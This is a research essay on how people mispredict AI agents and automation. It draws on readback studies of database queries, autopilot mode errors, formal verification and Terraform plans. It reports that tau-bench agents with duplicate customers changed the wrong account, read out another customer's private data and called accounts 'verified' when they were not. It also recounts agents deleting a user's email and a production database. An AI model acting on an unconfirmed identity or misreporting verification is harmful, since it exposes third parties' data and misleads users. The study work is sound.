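Zhao and colleagues also looked at 418 lookup tools. Of the tools that connect agents to outside services and limit the number of results, about 40% gave no sign that more records existed. In most of these cases, the underlying service supplied that sign but the software in between dropped it. Nearly all the tools returned at least ten records, however, so a search for Sophia Silva would normally show both reservations. Only four of the 418 clearly returned only the first match, and three of those were in test suites. In real use, the problem is therefore more likely to arise with long lists, such as hundreds of branches on a server, than with two people who share a name.

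One of those test suites is tau-bench, in which agents serve online-shop customers played by another language model. Its lookup takes a name and a postal code and returns the first customer who matches. The released data contain no duplicates, so the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postal code to each of 87 tasks and tested thirteen earlier agents. When the added customer came first in the data, the agents changed the wrong person's account or used that person's payment method in about a quarter of conversations. One told its customer, "I found your account, Yara", and cancelled an order belonging to the other Yara. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did no better, using the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations.

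The researchers compared this lookup with three alternatives. The figures below are percentages of conversations in which the simulated customer knew their own street address, averaged over both orders of the two customers:

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
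| Every match, street partly hidden | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |

With only one matching customer, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks. Showing every match prevented most wrong changes, but the agents often told the accounts apart by reading both and repeating private details. Hiding the house number reduced this, but the agents still read out the other customer's street name in nearly two thirds of the conversations where it could be counted.

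When two customers match, the street check withholds both accounts. The lookup returns an error message with a request for a street address, the agent asks the customer for it, and the lookup releases an account only if the address matches exactly one. The address is the kind of new evidence that the bound requires. The zeros follow from the design as long as the customer knows the address and gives it truthfully, so the completion result is the real finding. Zhao and colleagues did not test customers who lie or don't know their street. Anyone who knows an address can pass the check, so a shop would still need a separate way to verify who is asking.

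An agent that asks a question can still change the wrong account if the answer fits both customers' records. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed a reply that either customer could have given. In the other four, the agent had described the account as verified, and the simulated customer told it to go ahead.

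## Can the system say back what it has understood?

A computer system can restate a request before acting on it, as a waiter repeats an order before taking it to the kitchen. This restatement, called a readback, gives the user a chance to correct mistakes. Researchers tried the idea on databases decades before language models existed. Databases suit such tests because queries are short and exact, and a wrong one usually does no damage.

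### Watt's habitable languages

Early programs accepted only part of English, and users could not tell which part. In *Habitability*, Watt (1968) called a language habitable if people can express themselves in it without straying into sentences it does not allow. He thought every practical English interface had to be habitable. He also thought that a subset containing every English sentence appropriate to a subject would be impossibly large.

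Watt had described the difficulty three years earlier in *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars*. He imagined an American archaeologist talking to a French colleague who speaks a little English. The American begins with simple sentences and, as long as they succeed, tries slightly more complicated ones, until the Frenchman can't follow. The American finds it hard to stay within what his colleague understands because everything he says is ordinary English to him. Similarly, someone whose computer has accepted "Is a neuron here?" will naturally try "Can you find any neurons here?", which the program may reject. Watt thought people make this mistake less often in a programming language, where they know they aren't using their own language, but he knew of no experiment that had tested this.

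Harry Tennant's 1980 evaluation of PLANES, an early program for questioning a database in English, found that it failed on a third of even the simple queries. Users therefore gave up on harder ones, many of which it could have handled. They also could not tell whether PLANES lacked the concept they needed or just couldn't process their wording. Thompson, Ross and colleagues describe these results in *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* and present their own remedy, a program in which users build each sentence from menus. The menus offer only words that can legally come next, so the program can process every finished sentence.

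Habitability only concerns whether a system accepts a sentence. Language models accept almost any sentence but can still misinterpret it, so users need something other than a rejection to show them when they have been misunderstood.

### Codd's rendezvous

Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model behind SQL databases, proposed such a sign in *Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User* (1974). His casual user has no training and uses the database only occasionally. According to jpmonteiro's *Codd's Dream*, Codd warned designers not to assume that this user remembers anything from earlier sessions. Such a user cannot be expected to learn the limits of the system's English.

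Codd wanted the user and the system to agree on the query before the system ran it. The user asks a question in English, and the system asks for clarification if the question is ambiguous, incomplete or outside its coverage. The system then restates the query in English, and the user compares the restatement with what they wanted. Codd's group at IBM developed the idea into an experimental system, and *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978) presents it as a tool for formulating queries.

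The weak point of restatement is that users must compare it with what they originally wrote. Thompson and colleagues objected that users have some trouble doing this, though they gave no data. The wording should differ, because repeating the user's words would not show what the system had understood, so the user has to decide which differences matter.

### "Who were our best customers last quarter?"

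Suppose that a sales manager asks this question on 7 October 2026, and the system produces the following query:

```
SELECT customers.name, SUM(orders.amount) AS total
FROM customers JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE orders.ordered_on >= '2026-07-01'
  AND orders.ordered_on < '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY customers.id, customers.name
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 10;
```

| Line | Effect | Choice it makes |
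|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Shows each customer's name and the sum of their orders | "Best" means highest spending, whatever the profit |
| FROM … JOIN | Matches each order to the customer who placed it | Only orders count, and refunds are in another table |
| WHERE | Drops orders placed before 1 July | The quarter starts on 1 July |
| AND | Drops orders placed on or after 1 October | The quarter ends on 30 September |
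| GROUP BY | Adds up the orders separately for each customer | Two customers with the same name stay apart |
| ORDER BY | Puts the largest total first | None beyond the meaning of "best" |
| LIMIT | Keeps the first ten rows | The manager wants ten names |

A fluent restatement might be "Your ten best customers last quarter, ranked by how much they spent." The manager would probably approve it. But if the company's financial year starts in February, its last complete quarter ran from May to July, and the query covers only one of those three months. The manager can't tell this from the restatement because it repeats the ambiguous phrase "last quarter".

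A more literal version would be "For each customer, add up all orders placed from 1 July to 30 September 2026, sort the totals from largest to smallest, and show the first ten." A manager who meant a financial quarter with different dates can object without reading any SQL.

Even this version leaves out the refunds. If one customer ordered $50,000 worth of goods and returned $45,000 worth, while another ordered $20,000 worth and kept everything, the query puts the first customer on top, although the second brought in four times as much money. The literal restatement is accurate, but it doesn't mention refunds because the query never uses the refunds table, so the manager has to notice that they are missing.

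### Restatements computed from the query

*The REMIT System for Paraphrasing Relational Query Expressions into Natural Language* (Lowden and De Roeck, 1986) explains why it matters what a restatement is built from. Some programs of the time built it from their grammatical analysis of the user's question. The resulting English was natural, but the program could paraphrase a question that the database was unable to answer. REMIT built its restatement from the formal query, which contains exactly what the database will evaluate. It therefore also worked for people who wrote queries in a formal language. They needed restatements too. In a 1975 study by Thomas and Gould, which the paper cites, 27% of the queries were valid but did not match the question that the users thought they had asked.

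A language model that writes a restatement freely, drawing on its own reading of the request, has the same weakness as the programs that worked from the question. If it took "last quarter" to mean July to September, it may repeat "last quarter" instead of giving the dates. It could also write "after refunds" because sales reports normally include that, even though the query ignores refunds. The user would then approve something other than what runs. A restatement computed from the query by fixed rules cannot mention refunds that the query leaves out. A modern version, *λόγος* (2018), turns SQL into a graph and fills in text templates along its edges, so users can check the meaning before running the query.

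A computed restatement can still be unclear. For example, "customers in Texas with unpaid bills or closed accounts" may or may not include closed accounts in Ohio. Lowden and De Roeck found that punctuation and extra words could not resolve such ambiguities legibly, so REMIT put the conditions on separate, indented lines. REMIT also needed a human-written description of the database to turn a "less than" sign into "cheaper than" for prices and "before" for dates. If such a description wrongly labelled order amounts as "sales after refunds", a program of this kind would repeat the mistake in every restatement.

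### Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested computed restatements of a language model's code. They built an add-in for Excel in which people described a calculation in English. Codex, an OpenAI model of that period, wrote a short Python program, and the add-in ran it and put the answer in the spreadsheet. Users saw a list of the program's steps in plain English, never the Python itself. Separate software produced the list by analysing the program, and users could edit the steps and submit them again.

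The researchers illustrate this with a table of astronauts and the request "calculate average mission length". The model divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the label for Space Shuttle flights, appears in their list of missions. Astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle get an empty cell, which looks like a mistake. But Joseph Acaba, with 3,307 hours over one Shuttle flight and one Soyuz flight, would get 3,307 instead of 1,653.5, which looks plausible. The restated step includes "count 'STS' from column Missions", so users can see the error in both cases.

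The experiment had 24 participants, 12 using this add-in and 12 using a version that did not restate anything. That version instead prompted people to break the task into steps, specify what form the answer should take, and check that their request did not rely on background knowledge. Each person worked on three tasks while thinking aloud.

| | With restatement | Without restatement |
|---|---|---|
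| Tasks completed | All | All |
| Average total time | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Average requests, task 1 | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| Average requests, task 2 | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Average requests, task 3 | 4.50 | 2.42 |

None of the differences in time, number of requests, or questionnaire scores for effort and usability was statistically significant. The advantages appeared in how people worked and what they said. In the first task, participants had to find out how often the city of New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the American football final. For some participants, the model instead counted the games that New Orleans had hosted. One participant immediately saw in the restatement that the program had used the "Host City" column, and redirected it to "Winner".

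People with the restatement were also better at recognising a partly correct answer. They moved on to the next step of a problem 19 times, compared with seven times in the other group, who were more likely to discard a usable result. Seven of the 12 said they had learned wording from the restatements that reliably worked. Participants, especially non-programmers, also found the answers easier to trust. That helps only if the answers are correct, and because everyone solved every task, the experiment cannot show whether restatements prevent people from accepting wrong ones.

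The study's conditions were favourable. Only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, and the tables had 20 to 30 rows, few enough to check by eye. The add-in also displayed its restatement after running the program. That order is harmless when the program adds a column to a spreadsheet, but a restatement of a deletion has to appear before the program runs.

Liu and colleagues also fed the restatements back into the model. About 85% produced the same result, both for 126 test questions and for 191 requests from the experiment. So even an accurate description of a program may not be a reliable instruction for writing it again. Someone who corrects one step and resubmits the list should check the other steps too.

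### User studies of wrong SQL queries

A harder test is to give people queries that are known to be wrong. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, collected the mistakes of four systems that translate English into SQL. The best system, built on GPT-4, was correct on 86.7% of 2,288 questions from Spider, a widely used test, after the researchers removed the hardest category. It was correct on less than 50% of that category. These figures are dated because newer models have replaced GPT-4, but the 304 queries it got wrong are still useful examples of what a reader would have to catch.

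Ning and colleagues asked 26 people to look for and repair errors in queries, using three tools. One tool broke the query into smaller queries and explained each in words, another drew it as a diagram, and the third let the user discuss it in a chat. All three had only "limited impacts" on how quickly and accurately people found and fixed the errors. Earlier evaluations had been more favourable, but most had used simple errors.

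One likely reason is that many wrong queries sound right when described in English. Changing a single word would have fixed 58 of the 304. When asked "How many games are played for all students?", the GPT-4 system counted the entries in a table called Plays_Games, but it should have added up a column of games played in another table. "The number of games played by all students" describes both queries. A literal restatement would name the table, but it would help only a user who knew that the other table existed.

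Other errors depend on how the database stores its contents. The GPT-4 system looked for television channels whose high-definition field was "Yes", which the researchers classified as an error of upper and lower case, one of 36 it made. "Channels that have high-definition TV" correctly describes what the system was trying to find, so nobody could spot the mistake from that description. An empty list of channels would be a better clue, which is one reason to show the result with the explanation, as the system in *Speak to your Parser* (2020) does.

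Some of these errors may not be errors. When asked "What are the different membership levels?", all four systems listed the levels, and the test marked them wrong because its answer key gave the number of levels. Most people would probably expect the list. A readback would have helped here, because users can easily tell "list the levels" from "count the levels".

Explanations seem to help more when users can edit them. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets people correct a query by rewriting the explanation of a step. In tests on several datasets and with 24 participants, this performed better than several existing methods. Some of the same researchers worked on the less encouraging study, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Editing makes it easier to fix an error once the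 user has noticed it, which may account for much of the improvement. But a restatement that includes every choice in a query can be too long to check. *SQLucid* (2024), which also uses editable steps, draws on earlier studies in which users preferred concise explanations and students easily got lost in long and complex queries.

### Readings the user has not thought of

A user can object to a readback only if they know that another reading exists. The participant who saw "Host City" knew that hosting a game and winning it are different. A new sales manager who has never heard of the company's financial year will approve "1 July to 30 September". An airline customer who does not know about the second reservation for Sophia Silva has no reason to object to "Cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva".

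A system can help by listing the alternatives itself. When Thompson and colleagues' program found two grammatical structures for a sentence, it displayed each as an indented outline for the user to choose from. It could find those alternatives by analysing the sentence. But the grammar of "last quarter" doesn't indicate a financial year, so a system has to get that reading from knowledge of the company. A language model may well be able to use the fact that many companies' financial years differ from the calendar year. If it offers "July to September, or your last financial quarter?", even the new manager can ask a colleague. However, it can list only the readings it has identified.

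A database question usually becomes one query, which software can restate in full before running it. But an agent asked to "clean up old branches" hasn't written its commands when it starts. It can only describe the job in its own words, and its later commands may not match that description. Software can restate the action exactly only after the agent has listed the branches and written the delete command.

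## Why do people mispredict automation they have instructed themselves?

Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" has to predict what it will do before starting it. Airline pilots have faced a similar problem for decades. A pilot sets a target, such as an altitude, and the autopilot works the controls to reach it. Researchers and accident investigators have studied pilots more closely than almost anyone else who gives a machine a goal and lets it choose the steps, and they have found that even trained pilots often mispredict what the autopilot will do.

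### When the same button does different things

A mode, such as Caps Lock on a keyboard, is a setting that changes what an input does or what a display means. An airliner's automatic flight controls have many modes, and some airlines forbid pilots to use certain ones or require them to use others, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). People make a mode error when they give an input that suits one mode while the machine is in another.

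Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a cockpit display that shows the aircraft's target descent as either a rate or an angle, depending on the mode. On this display, 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees, though the two are easy to tell apart when spoken aloud.

Autopilots also change modes without being told to, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or when the pilot's settings would make it unsafe. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. They cite a crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the selection also started a mode that cut the engines to idle and ignored altitude limits. The pilot probably expected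 only the target to change. The crew did not discover the mode change until ten seconds before impact.

### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

Sarter and Woods tested how well 20 pilots understood the automation in a Boeing 737-300 by having them fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on airline routes and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller. An observer recorded what each pilot did, introduced failures and asked questions during quiet stretches.

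Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when the situation was unusual or when they had to say what the automation would do next:

| Task or question | Pilots who answered correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Which two main mode labels appear during take-off | 5 |
| At what altitude the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 |
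| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Where each of two kinds of automatic descent ends | 12 and 9 |

Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, pushes the levers towards take-off power. A pilot who pulls them back to abandon the take-off must therefore also switch it off, or they will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step. Three of them remembered it when asked directly, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case". One of the four who gave the right answer thought switching it off was just standard procedure and did not know why it mattered.

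Some pilots entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would understand that they wanted the aircraft to reach the new target.

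Many pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Ordinary flights seldom expose such gaps, because pilots can get by with a few familiar methods. Sarter and Woods designed their flight to expose them, and the pilots answered some questions in words instead of acting. The figures therefore don't measure how often pilots make these mistakes at work.

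*Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, a later simulator study of the Airbus A320's more advanced automation, found that pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by what the automation did. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the system did more on its own.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) concludes that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user has an incomplete idea of how it works, and the feedback about what it is doing is weak. Flight crews usually noticed the problem only when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Most cases had no serious consequences, often because the crew's experience made up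 for the poor design.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot wanted it to descend faster. The NTSB describes what happened next:

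1. The pilot selected a mode called "flight level change speed", which takes the aircraft to whatever altitude has been selected.
2. The selected altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb. AIN's *Asiana 214*, in the aviation press, gives the setting as 3,000 feet.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. That put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

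The same button would have started a descent if the selected altitude had been below the aircraft. When the pilot acted to stop the climb, that action also turned off automatic airspeed control. The NTSB included this "unintended deactivation" in its statement of the probable cause, which the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted. GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a news report on the findings, relays the argument that the pilots reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land safely.

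HOLD had a sensible purpose. Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that on older aircraft a pilot had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the engines briefly. With HOLD, the pilot can override the autothrottle by moving the levers. This saves a step, but the pilot can now also give up speed control by moving a lever for some other reason.

The accident had several causes. The NTSB also blamed the crew for not watching the airspeed and for waiting too long to abandon the landing, and found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not described the automation adequately. NTSB's *Operational Factors* adds that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and that the pilot was experienced but lacked critical manual flying skills. According to AIN, the other pilot most likely missed the first mode change because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow down. The NTSB recommended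 that Asiana reinforce its training in the callouts that go with inputs to these controls. A spoken callout gives a second person the chance to notice that the chosen mode does not fit the plan.

### Degani and Heymann's test

Whether an interface lets its users predict the machine can be checked on paper. Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, compare two diagrams, one of what the machine does and one of what the user believes it does. Suppose that the machine is in state q and the user believes it is in state p. When an event α moves the machine from q to q′, one of three things happens to the pair (q, p):

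- If the user can observe the event, the user's model must have a matching move from p to p′. The pair becomes (q′, p′).
- If the event is masked, the user sees only a signal Π(α), which other events may share. The user's model must have a move for that signal.
- If the event is unobserved, there is no signal. The machine moves on while the user's belief stays where it was, so the pair becomes (q′, p).

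The test follows every pair that can arise. The interface fails if the machine makes a visible move that the user's model doesn't include, or if the machine and the model ever disagree about something the user needs to know for the task.

A garage door with one button and a small display is enough to show how this works. If the door is moving, pressing the button stops it. If it is standing still halfway, pressing the button sends it in the opposite direction to its last movement. The machine therefore has two stopped states, one from which it will close and one from which it will open, but the display says "STOPPED" for both. Suppose a user believes that pressing the button always opens a stopped door:

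| Event | Machine | Display | User's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Opening | OPENING | Opening |
| Press | Stopped, will close next | STOPPED | Stopped, will open next |
| Press | Closing | CLOSING | Opening |

The last row is an error. If the door had been closing at the start, the same two presses would have opened it, as the user expected. Someone who has seen only that case could use the door for weeks without discovering the mistake.

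A user who knows the rule and remembers the last movement can predict the door correctly. Someone who comes home and finds it halfway open can't, even if they know the rule, because the display doesn't show which way it last moved. A power cut that resets the door so that the next press always opens it can mislead even the user who remembered, because they didn't see the reset. An arrow on the display showing which way the door will move next would solve the problem in each case. The manufacturer could also make every press from a standstill open the door, so that the last movement no longer matters.

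The Asiana crew's difficulty can be described the same way. A model in which the autothrottle always controls speed has one state for "autothrottle on". The aircraft had at least two, including HOLD, in which the autothrottle did not control speed.

The test depends on a usable diagram of the machine. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of such methods by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes formal verification as a way to prove that "an appropriately scaled model" has or lacks a property. The user's model must also be accurate, and people do not always read even a short rule the same way.

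### Rules that everyone can read

Home-automation services let people write rules of the form "if this, then that", for example to turn on the lights when the doorbell rings. In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) found that people disagreed about what simple rules would do, even though nothing in the rules was hidden. One reason was that "if" can introduce either an event, which happens at a moment, such as the doorbell ringing, or a state, which lasts for a while, such as rain.

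In the first study, 60 people read automation rules and predicted when each action would start and end. Most had never programmed, and only one had used IFTTT, a popular service for such rules. When the condition was an event, participants expected the action to start immediately in 75.8% of answers. When it was a state, they expected the action to start as soon as the state began in only 36.7% of answers, and many thought it could start at any time while the state lasted.

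They also disagreed about whether the lights would go off again. In the system the researchers had in mind, lights stay on until another rule turns them off. About 56% of answers matched this behavior for event rules, but only 33% did for state rules such as "If it is raining, then turn the lights on". Many people expected the lights to go off when the rain stopped.

In a second study, 42 people wrote rules. One task was to have the system email them on days when they got to work by 9:00, when work started. Half of them wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which requires two events at exactly the same moment. That rule would almost never run, and never for someone who arrived early. In another task, the heating had to stay off unless it was cold outside. Thirty-three people wrote a rule to turn it on, but only six also wrote one to turn it off.

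These people's mistake was understandable, because "If it is raining, turn the lights on" can reasonably mean that the lights should go off when the rain stops, and another system might work that way. The participants were also working with somebody else's wishes instead of their own. But whichever interpretation the designers choose, some users will expect another.

In a later study, Zancanaro et al. (2022) found that explaining how the system evaluates the rules improved people's accuracy. They also found signs that using "when" for events and "while" for states helped. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, however, "when" may not have helped people tell events from states any better than "if" did, although they tended to prefer it for events.

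An agent may handle such requests better than a fixed rule, because it can infer from "keep the heating off unless it's cold" that it has to turn the heating off again when it warms up. It could also ask the user. But the same ambiguity arises when a user writes "while I'm on holiday, forward invoices to Dana" and doesn't say what should happen when they return.

### One text box, many hidden states

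An agent fails Degani and Heymann's test easily, because the user sees the same text box and types the same words while much of what determines the result is out of sight. For "clean up old branches", the hidden differences might include these:

| Part of the hidden state | A difference that could change the result |
|---|---|
| Conversation | An hour ago, the user was discussing the laptop, or the server |
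| Memory | The agent has a saved note that "old" means 90 days |
| Files | A file in the project says never to delete unmerged work |
| Tools | The agent can delete branches on the server, or only list them |
| Model version | The provider replaced the model last night |

These factors add to the different ways the words themselves can be read. The user could look up some of these factors, but few people reread a long conversation or a settings file before typing a four-word instruction. Others can change without the user seeing it. For instance, when a conversation grows too long, the software may replace the older part with a summary that leaves out an instruction. One user reported that this had happened after an agent started deleting her email in early 2026.

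In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues with two matching reservations, the same sentence from the customer led to different actions depending on what the search returned. The newest models also held back in some cases where earlier ones often went ahead. That is an improvement, but a user who had learned what to expect from an older agent would have mispredicted the newer one.

Small changes in wording can also affect what an agent does. In the same experiments, the false assurance "There is only one" made some of the earlier agents more likely to act. A user might add such a sentence to be helpful, without expecting it to affect whether the agent checks.

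An agent can behave differently even when nothing visible has changed. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of output, and the software usually picks one partly at random. An early difference can lead to a different search, whose results then affect every later step. Suppose a job takes 20 tool calls, and the agent has a 98% chance of making its usual choice at each one. The chance that it makes the usual choice every time is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so it departs from its usual path in about one run in three. Many departures, such as reading two files in a different order, do no harm.

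A few successful trials are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent deletes the wrong thing in one run out of 20, and the runs are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through ten runs without a mistake.

### Generalising from what a model got right

Users can't test an agent on every task, so they generalise from the tasks they have seen. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 subjects and kinds of task, in which people saw whether one question had been answered correctly and then judged how likely another was to be answered correctly. People generalised in consistent ways that software could predict, but the language models' successes and failures did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do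 worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a strong model's correct answers made people confident about other questions, including some that it got wrong.

Newer models have replaced the ones in that study and make fewer mistakes on questions of this kind. The study also looked at answers, which a person can read before using, rather than actions. It still gives reason to doubt that better models will automatically be easier to predict. If users' confidence grows faster than the model's reliability, they will hand over tasks they would once have checked.

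More recent evidence about agents is limited. In 2025, Shome and colleagues watched first-time users both overestimate and underestimate their agents, but the researchers did not test whether the users could predict particular actions. A more direct test would copy Sarter and Woods by pausing an agent halfway through a job, asking the user what it will do next, and then letting it continue.

### Where agents differ from autopilots

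Users may predict agents less well than pilots predict autopilots, because pilots are trained and licensed and most users of agents have had no training. But autopilots apply their rules literally. The Asiana pilot wanted to descend, and the automation began to climb because of a number someone had set earlier. An agent that can consider the purpose of a request might have noticed the contradiction.

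The flexibility that prevents such errors also makes an agent's behaviour harder to describe. Engineers can list an autopilot's modes and work out what each will do with a given input, and an airline can teach pilots the list. Nobody can make a similar list for a language model, because its behaviour may depend on any sentence in its input, so nobody can draw a complete diagram for Degani and Heymann's test.

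But the user doesn't need a complete diagram, because the test counts only disagreements that matter for the task. Someone who wants old branches deleted has to know whether the agent is working on the laptop or the server, and whether it can delete unmerged work. An interface could always display both facts, like the arrow on the garage door. This would rule out some of the worst surprises, though the user still wouldn't know which branches the agent will delete.

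Users of agents also often have more time than pilots. An aircraft on its final approach keeps descending while the pilot works out which mode it is in, but deleting old branches from a server can usually wait until someone has looked at the list.

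## How do engineers and payment systems check an intent before it takes effect?

Network engineers, cloud engineers and payment companies have built ways to check a request before it takes effect. A network engineer can prove that a set of rules keeps guests from reaching a server. A cloud engineer can print a list of the machines that a change would delete. A shopper can sign a spending limit that the payment system enforces. Each method works largely because it covers a narrow range of actions.

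### Intent in computer networks

A company network contains many devices, including firewalls, which let some traffic through and block the rest. Setting up each device by hand is slow, and the settings may contradict one another. In intent-based networking, the operator states the desired result and software works out the settings. *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines an intent as a set of goals and outcomes for the network that doesn't specify how to achieve them. The document records the consensus of a research group and is not an official internet standard. Its "users" are professional network operators.

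In one example from Clemm and colleagues, an operator wants a customer's traffic kept off a particular vendor's equipment, even if the service gets worse. This intent states both the outcome and what the operator will sacrifice for it. They call a rule such as "block traffic to these addresses unless it comes from those" a policy rather than an intent, because it prescribes what to do in certain circumstances. "Guests cannot reach the payroll server" is a borderline case because it describes an outcome, but an operator would probably achieve it with exactly such a rule.

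They describe a cycle that runs for as long as the intent is in force:

1. The software takes in the operator's statement and asks about anything missing or contradictory.
2. It translates the statement into settings for the devices.
3. It deploys those settings.
4. It monitors the network and compares what happens with what the operator wanted.
5. It corrects any deviation, or reports it to the operator in terms that relate to the original intent.

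Clemm and colleagues call the monitoring and correction "assurance". It is necessary because a network can gradually stop meeting an intent, for instance when someone makes a conflicting change. They call this "intent drift". The software can correct drift on its own, and the operator can revise the intent after seeing the results.

### Proving that guests cannot reach the payroll server

Monitoring finds a mistake only after the settings are live, but a network verifier can find it earlier by analysing the rules without sending traffic. Data crosses a network in packets, each labelled with a source address, a destination address and a port number that identifies the service, such as web pages or remote login. Nobody can test every possible packet, because there are too many combinations of these labels. In the older but still common version of the internet protocol, an address has 32 bits,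 so the two addresses alone allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take more than half a million years to test at a million a second.

A verifier therefore works with whole sets of packets. Suppose that the payroll server is one of several finance servers, and that a firewall applies the first rule that matches each packet:

| Order | From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Finance servers | 443 (secure web pages) | Allow |
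| 2 | Guests | Payroll server | Any | Block |
| 3 | Anyone | Anywhere | Any | Allow |

Rule 1 lets through packets from guest addresses to port 443 on the payroll server. Rule 2 blocks all other guest packets to that server, so none are left for rule 3. The property is therefore false, and the verifier can produce a counterexample, such as a guest's laptop opening the payroll web page. If the engineer swaps the first two rules, the firewall blocks all guest packets to the payroll server, which proves the property for every such packet.

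When there are several devices, the verifier follows the set of packets along every possible path, removes those that each device would block, and collects the ones that arrive. This is more reliable than trying a few connections. An engineer who tried a remote login from the guest network under the original rules would have found it blocked, and might have wrongly concluded that the server was safe.

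The proof is just as good whether a person or a language model wrote the rules, because the verifier does not rely on the writer's explanation. The operator still has to make some decisions when a model translates a request into rules. Suppose a firewall has only rules 1 and 3, and an operator asks a model to block guests from payroll. If the model puts the new rule below rule 1, guests can still open the web page, but putting it above rule 1 may cut off contractors who use the guest Wi-Fi to submit their hours. The operator has to decide which to choose, because the existing rules do not show whether anyone meant to give contractors that access.

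Someone also has to turn the English sentence into a property that a program can test, which means deciding which addresses count as guests and checking whether the payroll server has a second address. If a model writes both the rules and the property and misreads "guests" the same way in each, the proof will succeed for the wrong property. The operator still has much less to check, because the property may be a single line while the rules run to hundreds. But the proof covers only the network as described to the verifier, and that description may omit a forgotten Wi-Fi access point. The proof also covers only packets, so it does not rule out a guest borrowing an employee's computer.

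### How Terraform computes a preview

Many companies rent servers, databases and networks from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Terraform, a widely used tool for managing them, can create or destroy entire setups, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers write files that describe what should exist, and Terraform works out the operations needed. It records what it manages in a state file.

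Before changing anything, Terraform can compute a preview, which it calls a plan. If D is the set of things the engineer wants and R is the set in the state file, the plan has three parts:

- create everything in D that is not in R
- delete everything in R that is not in D
- change anything in both whose settings differ

For example, suppose the files describe a website and a database, and the state file lists the database and an old test server. The plan is then to create the website and delete the test server. Fixed rules produce this plan, as they produced REMIT's restatements.

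Terraform normally checks the current condition of each thing in the state file with the cloud provider, so it detects if somebody has made the database larger. It does not search for things the state file leaves out. If the file is missing, R is empty, and Terraform plans to create everything again, even if it all already exists. The `terraform destroy` command ignores D and deletes everything in R, so its effect depends entirely on the state file.

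### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the system behind DataTalks.Club's online courses, including two and a half years of homework and projects. Alexey Grigorev describes how he let this happen in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he put them in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

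He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. He let the agent run both the plan and the command that carries it out. When he saw a long list of things to create, he realised something was wrong, because those things already existed. He cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

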